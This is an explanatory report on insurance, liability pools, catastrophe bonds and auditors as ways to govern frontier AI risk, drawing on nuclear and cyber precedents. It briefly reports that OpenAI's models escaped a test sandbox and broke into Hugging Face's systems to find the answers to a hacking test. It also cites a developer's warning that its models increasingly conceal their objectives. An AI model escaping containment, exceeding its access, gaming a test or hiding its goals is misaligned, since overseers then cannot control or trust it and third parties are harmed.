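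Most business policies in force were written before generative AI spread and do not mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses that they never priced. More than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude such losses. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) finds exclusions spreading through both general liability and professional errors policies. Some insurers are only keeping the option open. AIG, for example, has no current plans to use its exclusion.

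EconoFact points out that an exclusion is hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI played a part in the loss. To get round this, the insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that covers claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose its cover because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

CSIS worries mainly that companies without cover will be slow to adopt AI. The effect on safety is more mixed. A solvent company that loses its cover must pay for its own accidents, which removes the moral hazard. But an exclusion applies equally to careful and careless users, and victims of a company with few assets may get nothing. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

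Frontier developers cannot buy much cover at any price. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor notes that the figure was disputed. In the trillion-dollar example, $1 billion of care would cut the premium on a policy of that size by $1.5 million. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, but Kevin Kalinich of Aon,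 the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, also says that the insurance industry lacks the capacity to cover model providers.

The shortage exists partly because many losses might happen at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them pays about $100 million a year and hardly ever more than $140 million. If they all use the same AI model and it fails them all at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve.

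Developers have passed much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS finds comparable terms at Anthropic and other providers. The copyright indemnities are an exception. These terms do not bind third parties harmed by the model, but a small customer sued by one may get little help from the developer.

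### Specialist insurers and the evidence on inspection

A few specialists do sell AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla insures clients for up to $25 million against losses, including those caused by a model's false statements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in cover.

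AIUC comes closest to the private regulator that the theory describes. It insures only clients that hold a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Outside evaluators test the client's system every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every agent a client runs, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk.

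These products show that an insurer can make coverage conditional on inspection, but not yet that inspection reduces harm. Their payout limits are tiny compared with a frontier developer's possible liabilities. They are also aimed largely at businesses that sell or use AI tools. Those businesses' customers already have reasons to demand reliable products, so by Trout's analysis this is where insurers have the least to improve.

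Ordinary insurers know much less about their clients. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and that they collected little data on it when selling policies. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks at all. Some insurers have started to ask clients about AI. Beazley, for example, now asks structured questions about AI governance, though it relies on what clients report about themselves.

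Insurers also have trouble assessing frontier models. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos looks, in economic terms, like voluntary testing, but it also kept most underwriters from examining the model. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions, together with benchmarks on which every leading model scores near the top, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

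### What happened in cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data theft has existed since the late 1990s, so it offers the best available record of how insurers handle a fast-changing digital risk. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that these insurers mostly failed to make their clients safer.

Cyber insurers could not tell how often attacks happened, because the law required companies to report breaches of personal data but few other incidents, and most companies kept quiet about the rest. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caught insurers unprepared in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

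Insurers also judged individual clients poorly. They relied on long questionnaires that often failed to show whether a company had configured its safeguards properly. They based most premiums on revenue and industry, so companies that spent more on security seldom paid less for insurance. Insurers hesitated to inspect more closely because they feared clients would move to a less demanding rival. This is a collective action problem among insurers, since all of them might gain if they all inspected strictly.

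Insurers' interests sometimes conflicted with safety. Schwarcz and Wolff describe lawyers, supplied by insurers after an attack, who discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms. Paying may be the cheapest option for one insurer and its client, but these payments arguably financed attacks on others.

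### Trout's reply

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks insurers have begun to learn from it. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, often with data from cloud providers, instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second login step. Trout also denies that the lack of loss records is a fatal obstacle. Insurers can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it themselves, they already know what lawsuits cost, and nuclear insurers estimated accident rates fairly well from very few accidents.

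Continuous scanning answers the complaint that insurers cannot see what clients do, but it is less clear how well the method carries over to AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally has an interest in this conclusion because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence on AI risk, but the claim suggests that insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber checklist. Testing by attack also has limits. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. An insurer's testers would presumably be no better at measuring it.

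Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. This shows that insurers have learned to charge enough in total, but not that there are fewer attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff describe just such a market, in which insurers profit but clients are no safer. Trout's better argument is that even crude premiums rise with a company's size and activity, so they discourage excessive activity. Such premiums would make AI developers pay some of the cost of future disasters now, which may restrain the industry's growth. But premiums that don't depend on precautions give no lab a reason to run more tests than its rival.

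Trout cites workplace accidents as evidence that insurers can reduce harm. American laws of the 1910s made employers clearly responsible for these accidents, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices changed in the same years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. Workplace injuries are also frequent, visible and easy to trace to an employer. Schwarcz and Wolff themselves expect insurers to cope with AI risks that share those features, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

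Trout and Schwarcz and Wolff disagree mainly about rare disasters. Trout argues that insurers have the strongest reason to inspect when a single loss could ruin them, because they cannot protect themselves by spreading the risk over many clients. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to sell less cover instead, which is what has happened so far. Trout also expected this, and concludes that government must push insurers into the market. If it does not, large developers will probably rely on captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A captive has only the group's own money behind it and cannot easily overrule its owner, so Trout would not let it satisfy an insurance requirement.

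Both sides want better information first. Schwarcz and Wolff favour compulsory incident reports, and both they and Trout support California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to disclose risks and safeguards. Loss data is a public good for insurers because an insurer that publishes its claims records helps its competitors set prices. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

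### The case for making insurance compulsory

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that the government set a minimum amount of liability insurance for frontier developers and check that insurers are solvent. Insurers would then judge which models are safe enough to insure, using outside specialists if they wished. Weil prefers insurers to paid auditors because an insurer loses its own money when it approves a dangerous company.

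Weil argues that, despite the shortage of data, an insurer needs only a price at which it will accept the risk, not the exact probability of a disaster. It can look at the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer plans to release the model. It charges more when there is little evidence, so a developer can cut its premium by making its systems easier to examine. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it, would trigger a new assessment.

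If a company cannot afford its premium, Weil thinks the insurance is working as intended, because the price reflects the danger. This is true only if the price is roughly right. An insurer that knows little about the risk may raise the premium so much to cover its uncertainty that it stops a safe project, and a small lab would be unable to pay sooner than a rich one.

The record of cyber insurance also casts doubt on the claim that insurers judge risk well because they pay for their mistakes. Cyber insurers paid heavily for ransomware, and many responded by raising prices for all clients. Weil acknowledges that bearing the risk is not sufficient, and would add rules requiring clients to bear part of the loss and insurers to hold enough capital.

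A larger difficulty is how much cover the law could require. If it required $200 billion and insurers offered only a few hundred million, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil therefore limits the requirement to the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. This layer may add little to what victims could recover from the richest developers. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Trout, and then rapidly restricted terrorism cover or left the market. Anthropic's funds are about four times that sum. Compulsory insurance would add much more to what victims could recover from a small developer, while its main benefit at a large one would be inspection by an insurer with its own money at stake.

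Weil argues that insurance would still reduce the risk of uninsurable disasters, because the same precautions prevent small accidents and large ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a hacking test. Tighter containment would have prevented that incident and would also help against a model that did serious damage. But precautions that only matter in a catastrophe would earn no discount on premiums.

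### Why liability has to come first

A liability insurer pays only what its client legally owes. If victims cannot win in court, the insurer expects no claims, so it charges almost nothing and has no reason to inspect the developers it covers, even if the law requires them to buy large policies.

If victims in the trillion-dollar example would win their case half the time, halving the risk of disaster saves the insurer half as much, and the cover needed to make care worthwhile rises from $200 billion to $400 billion. If they would win one time in five, it rises to $1 trillion, the entire loss. At lower odds, no policy can make care worthwhile through its premium, because an insurer never pays more than the damage.

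The Hugging Face break-in shows how uncertain such a claim can be. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had no agreed remedy. It asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer took too little care. That is difficult when the industry has no settled standard of care and the developer holds most of the evidence. The negligence rule also makes lawyers a good investment for insurers, as they were in cyber insurance, because weakening a victim's case reduces claims just as preventing an accident does. Trout proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were careless, as the law already does for nuclear power. Their insurers would then have less to gain from disputing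 fault and more from preventing harm. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have increased developers' liability.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that stricter liability would do much to reduce many AI risks, since insurers might again protect clients from lawsuits without making the clients' systems safer. Their argument supports adding reporting rules, but insurance would still depend on liability, because even a perfectly informed insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm that neither it nor its client will pay for.

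### Disasters too large for an insurer

Insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $10 billion of capital loses at most $10 billion whether a disaster causes $100 billion or $1 trillion in damage, so its premium doesn't reflect the difference. Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and leaving the most extreme dangers to public oversight.

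He also suggests that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after near misses. Suppose the practices that give the company its 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster also cause a near miss in one year out of ten, and that the same $1 billion of care halves both risks. If each near miss cost the company more than $20 billion in damages, care would save it over $1 billion a year. A company with $50 billion could pay damages of that size, but not the $100 billion per near miss needed to match the full expected harm of $10 billion a year. Damages this large would also give the company a strong reason to hide a near miss that it alone may know about.

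## Sharing catastrophic losses across the industry

In the 1950s the nuclear industry had much the same trouble finding insurance that AI developers have now. Private insurers could cover only part of the damage from the worst conceivable accident, and it was widely believed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. Congress set a limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now caps what the industry owes for an accident and makes the owners of all large American reactors share the cost.

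### How reactor owners pay for each other's accidents

The table shows the money available after an accident at one reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
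| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No set amount |

The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the first layer. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million for it in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The second layer costs owners nothing until an accident happens. After that, they have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for all the money.

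The act also makes reactor owners take on all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Victims do not have to prove that the owner was careless or work out whether a supplier was to blame.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so the second remains untested. The second layer depends on promises from reactor owners, who may be short of money. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the audit office of Congress, examined the insurance rules for reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies do not normally have to pay their debts.

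### The objection that the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it protects owners from the cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the owners' liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. If one reactor has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of damage, the expected damage is $9 million a year, but the industry would pay only $1.6 million of it. The other $7.4 million would fall on victims, or on taxpayers if Congress decided to help.

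Supporters reply that without the act, victims might get less money and get it later. This is a good answer on compensation, because a utility with unlimited liability and $5 billion of assets can pay only $5 billion, while the pool can pay three times as much.

This arrangement is weaker on safety because owners pay the same amount per reactor under the second layer, however well they run it. It also gives them little reason to watch one another. If a badly run reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, it adds $158,000 a year to the expected bill for each of the other 94 reactors, or nearly $15 million in total. That would be enough for thorough inspections, but no owner would pay for them alone.

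### How INPO inspects its members

Nuclear plant owners set up a joint inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, mainly because they feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them. INPO is a non-profit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

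Every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 to each nuclear site. The team studies the site's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks there. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president privately shows the chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 must explain it at that meeting, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. As of 2010, about 40 per cent of the grades were 1s, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The public never sees the grades, but INPO tells the NRC about serious problems.

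The grades affect what owners pay for insurance to stabilise and clean up their own plant after an accident. NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site, separate from the liability insurance that Price-Anderson requires. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its customers, which charges less for sites with top INPO grades. NEIL also requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight, and as of 2010 no owner had ever left. The rating agency AM Best notes that NEIL can charge each member an extra ten times its annual premium, so one member's accident can cost all of them money.

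This private system therefore depends on a public rule, because an owner could leave both NEIL and INPO if the NRC did not require the insurance. NEIL's discounts protect the public only because a reactor accident that harms the neighbours also wrecks the owner's plant. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model would leave the developer's data centres intact, so insurance on the developer's property would not reward it for preventing the attack.

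### Did peer pressure make reactors safer?

INPO's best-known success came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little, INPO sent more letters and inspectors. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peers forced change on a reluctant company, but it took more than three years and an order from the regulator.

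The industry's record improved over the same period. INPO's chief executive says in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that a typical reactor in the 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced 91 per cent and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

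These figures do not separate INPO's effect from the effects of regulation, new equipment and experience. INPO inspected every American plant, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison. Owners would also have pursued higher output without peer pressure, because it makes money. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as surprisingly successful. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and questions whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

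The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped, but only as a supplement to government. It contrasted INPO with a voluntary American programme that, from 2004, let investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended that programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Shipping's mutual clubs

Shipowners have insured one another for much longer. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) dates their first club to 1855, a year after a British law exposed them to claims that ordinary insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now insure over 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above about $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for claims of up to $3.1 billion. A member that ignores the safety rules may have to pay more or lose its cover.

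The clubs show that rivals can run a mutual, since shipowners compete for the same cargo. But shipping accidents, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough for the clubs to learn from experience, and even their final backstop of about $9 billion would cover less than 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss. Afroze proposes similar compulsory pools for AI in finance, health care and recruitment, where most losses would be far smaller.

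### A pool of frontier developers

Nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers, although the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law like Price-Anderson's second layer. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, called the residual liability. American states already use a similar arrangement to protect policyholders when an insurer fails.

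Suppose each of six developers owes up to $20 billion for a disaster that any of the others causes. One of them is the company from the earlier insurance example, with $50 billion of assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Its risk costs each of the other five an expected $0.2 billion a year, or $1 billion in total, which gives them a reason to watch it.

The other five members also have a reason to pay for the risky developer's precautions. Halving the risk would save the developer $0.25 billion a year and the other five $0.1 billion each. If the precaution costs $0.6 billion, the developer won't buy it alone, but all six gain if the others contribute between $0.35 billion and $0.5 billion in total. This is a Coasean bargain with six parties instead of millions. If the precaution costs $1 billion, as in the insurance example, their combined saving of $0.75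 billion is too small, and each member's maximum payment would have to exceed $30 billion for the bargain to be worthwhile.

Friedman also expects the pool to encourage developers to share safety methods, because a developer whose methods make a rival safer can expect to pay less itself.

Moral hazard depends on when the pool starts to pay. If the careless developer must first spend everything it has, it loses as much as it would have without the pool. Friedman also considers rescuing a developer earlier, such as when it is close to a safety breakthrough. In the example, if the pool paid everything above $20 billion, halving the risk would save the careless developer only $0.1 billion a year instead of $0.25 billion. To limit this moral hazard, Friedman would make the developer repay the pool over time.

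Each member's share of the bill would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. All three measure a member's size rather than how careful it is. A member could reduce its share by shrinking but not by testing its models more thoroughly, so the formula would also need to include inspection results.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) prefers to collect the money in advance through compulsory insurance. The developer alone would owe damages, regardless of fault and up to a cap. Trout sees little benefit in a cap far above $200 billion, because he expects such a cap to make developers do less rather than take more care. He favours a mutual like NEIL, and developers would be unable to leave it for a more lenient insurer.

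Trout also thinks that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now, based on someone else's estimate of the risk. Under Friedman's scheme, an overconfident lab would not expect its own conduct to lead to a bill, and it might dismiss the risk from its rivals as well. The scheme also collects payments after a disaster, and a disaster bad enough to bankrupt one AI company would probably reduce the value of all the others just as their payments fell due. Trout objects more generally that alternatives to insurance seem to reinvent what insurance already does.

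### Collusion, newcomers and outsiders

A pool needs information that rivals normally keep from each other. An inspector on loan from one AI lab would learn about another's methods and release plans. Reactor owners had less to hide because they used a small number of well-known designs. But an INPO executive says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that INPO has had to draft non-disclosure agreements so that it can talk to some developers of new reactors. An AI pool could employ only permanent inspectors, but they would need to understand frontier models as well as the labs' own staff do. INPO attracts nuclear experts by matching the industry's pay. Labs that meet to discuss safety could also fix prices or delay products. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests adding an explicit exemption to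 the law.

Members could also collude against victims. Before a disaster, each member gains if the others take more care. Afterwards, they all save money if the victims lose in court, so a rival that knows what the careless lab did wrong has a reason to keep quiet.

Monitoring also invites free riding. If inspecting the risky developer costs $0.3 billion a year and halves the risk, the other five together save $0.5 billion. But each saves only $0.1 billion, so each would rather let someone else inspect. INPO avoids this by charging every utility according to the number of reactors it owns, and an AI pool would also need compulsory fees.

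A start-up could not credibly promise $20 billion, so if the law required it, only the richest companies could build frontier models. Price-Anderson exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the second layer, which is reasonable because a small reactor has less radioactive material to release. A similar exemption for small AI labs would be harder to justify, because a small lab might build a model as dangerous as a large lab's. Existing members might also use safety standards to keep out competitors. The blogger Devanney argues that large utilities control INPO and have little interest in welcoming newcomers, although INPO has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need. Trout is less worried about entry barriers in AI because he expects a few companies to dominate anyway.

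Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence to operate, so the government can make every owner join the nuclear pool. A foreign AI developer with no American assets could ignore a bill for its share of the losses. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can also make it unclear who is liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and gives patients false information. The company is fairly clearly liable at home, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is liable too.

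Outsiders also avoid the pool's fees and inspections, so they can undercut its members, just as a third lab can undercut two that have agreed to be careful. International pools could bring in some outsiders, but the nuclear precedent provides little extra money. According to the NRC, a treaty on nuclear damage adds at most about $57 million to the $16.3 billion available for an American accident.

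### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors would put a principal of, say, $1 billion into a separate company that keeps it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster (the trigger) happened before the bond expired, the principal would pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back. Unlike a promise from a rival, this money would still be there if the whole AI industry crashed.

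Choosing what triggers a payout is difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a certain amount of resources, is faster, but the event might occur without much harm or not occur in a real catastrophe. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments about which developer was at fault, but it gives each developer less reason to be careful.

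The likely buyers are hedge funds and specialist funds that already own catastrophe bonds. They like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the stock market. An AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, so AI Frontiers suggests that buyers could bet against those shares to protect themselves.

That proposal assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that investors lose the principal, and a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent to attract them. On a $1 billion bond, the developer would pay $100 million to $140 million a year for an expected annual payout of $20 million. Few developers would issue such bonds voluntarily, especially if a catastrophe would bankrupt them anyway, so the bonds would probably have to be compulsory.

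If the developer halved the risk to 1 per cent, the expected payout would fall by $10 million a year. Investors charge several times the expected loss, so on the same pricing formula the developer would save $50 million to $70 million, provided that investors believed the risk had halved. Persuading them would require an independent index of each lab's safety practices. But if the disaster would cause a $1 trillion loss, halving the risk is worth $10 billion a year to society, so the developer's saving would be less than 1 per cent of the benefit.

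The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. Their prices would be public, unlike INPO's grades, and would show which labs worried investors most. But a high coupon could also mean investors distrusted the trigger or disliked the uncertainty.

### Payments that depend on how things turn out

Premiums and coupons require somebody to estimate the risk in advance, and developers disagree about it. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments between companies that do not depend on such an estimate. Each company receives

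(a − A) × p(Ω)

where a is the amount of some activity that the company chooses and A is the average across all companies. Ω is an outcome that everyone can observe, and p(Ω) is a price that depends on it. A regulator announces the price schedule beforehand. If the result is negative, the company pays. The payments add up to zero, because the amounts above the average always equal the amounts below it.

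One of the paper's examples is cybersecurity, and the method would work similarly for AI safety. Suppose the average lab spends $1 billion on safety, a cautious lab spends $1.5 billion and a lax one spends $0.5 billion. After a quiet year, the price might be $0.10 for each dollar above or below the average, so the lax lab pays $50 million and the cautious one receives $50 million. After a year of serious incidents, the price might be $2, which raises both amounts to $1 billion. A lab that privately expects serious incidents has a reason to spend more now, and nobody has to agree on how likely they are.

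Andrei and Garlappi prove that if the price equals the value to society of a little more of the activity, companies make the best choices possible without revealing what they know. The regulator must know how much society values the outcome and how the activity affects it, but doesn't need to know the odds. They also apply this method to an AI arms race in which companies invest to take customers from each other. The price in that case is negative, so companies that invest more than average pay those that invest less. This example concerns wasteful competition for market share, not catastrophe.

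The proof assumes very many small companies. With six labs, each lab's spending makes up a sixth of the average, so a lab that spends an extra $6 million raises the average by $1 million and gets credit for only $5 million. Comparing each lab with the average of the other five would fix this, but a large lab could still influence the outcome that sets the price.

Disagreement also remains a problem if some labs are badly wrong about the risk. A lab that is sure there will be no disaster expects low prices, so it spends little on safety and may pay little for years. If a disaster then happens, the lab can pay only what it has. Safety spending is also easy to exaggerate, since a lab can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. The payments go to other labs, so victims would still need a separate claim.

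### Disasters that nobody survives

All these schemes deter carelessness with the threat of a later payment. If a training run killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim damages, award them or lose an investment. The expected payout for that outcome is therefore zero, however likely it is, so it adds nothing to insurance premiums, bond coupons or the amount rivals expect to pay. The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a reason for caution, but they had that reason before anyone bought insurance, and it doesn't make them take everyone else's deaths into account.

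Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay before a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to collect. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work. Courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to the risk of extinction, and developers might spend money on good lawyers rather than on safety. Such awards might also violate the constitutional right to due process.

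Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort. After a disaster that people survive, a government can pay far more than any pool because it can tax and borrow. It also can't credibly refuse to help victims or to rescue a vital industry, so to some extent it already insures developers for free. Tran asks whether taxpayers should carry such risks for a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Trout's answer is to charge developers in advance, with a fee for each large training run. The government used to charge reactor owners for similar cover, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum output, so owners could lower it only by building a smaller plant.

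Trout would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Respondents would earn more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted, which makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their own fees, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when it set that developer's fee. The revenue would help pay for safety research.

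Because the fee is due before training, it can discourage training runs that risk even extinction. But it doesn't work as insurance against extinction because, as Trout notes, governments can't pay afterwards either. He accepts that the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. The fee also depends heavily on the survey. If the government valued the loss at $1,000 trillion, the fee for a training run would be $1 billion at a risk of one in a million and $100 billion at a risk of one in 10,000. There are no past human extinctions to show which estimate is closer.

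## Safety auditors paid by the companies they check

Insurers, industry pools and catastrophe bonds all depend on someone finding out how careful a developer is. Safety auditors are outside experts who do this by inspecting the company and reporting their findings. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the auditors' income depends on the companies they judge. AI developers have mostly chosen their own auditors too, although some of those auditors refuse payment.

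### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a market in oversight under government supervision. The government sets targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every company in the field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them. A regulator whose clients miss the government's targets can lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

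Governments struggle to write technical rules for AI and to hire the engineers who could help. Many have therefore left the details to private standards bodies, which do not answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, and under the licence they could not share the copies. They propose that elected governments set the goals and private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching them. A regulator licensed in several countries could oversee a developer in all of them, even if those countries never agreed on common rules.

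Private regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on strictness, because the licence sets the result they must achieve. This works only if the government can measure that result. It can do so for car safety by counting crashes. Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and a lax inspection for that risk might go unnoticed until an attack. They propose that a group of experts license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable. Those experts would have to judge the testers' methods instead of counting results, so the government would still need much of the expertise it lacks.

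### Private governance and SB 813

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, certified developers would not be liable when their customers misused their models. Fathom, a non-profit with which Ball is affiliated, turned the idea into model legislation.

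California's SB 813 originally proposed a similar arrangement. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the 2025 bill would have given developers immunity from claims for personal injury and property damage caused by certified models. The state attorney general would have chosen the certifiers, and Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one. Opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers.

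Immunity weakens a developer's reasons to take care. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would save $80 million in expected damages. A developer that has to pay damages will take the precaution. A developer with immunity will take it only if the certifier requires it, and the certifier may not have thought of it. Weil criticises the immunity for this reason.

The bill changed a good deal before it passed. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The Assembly approved the final version by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must certify independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess whether AI systems comply with state law (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify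 AI*, 2026). CIO Dive's summary of the signed law mentions no immunity. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

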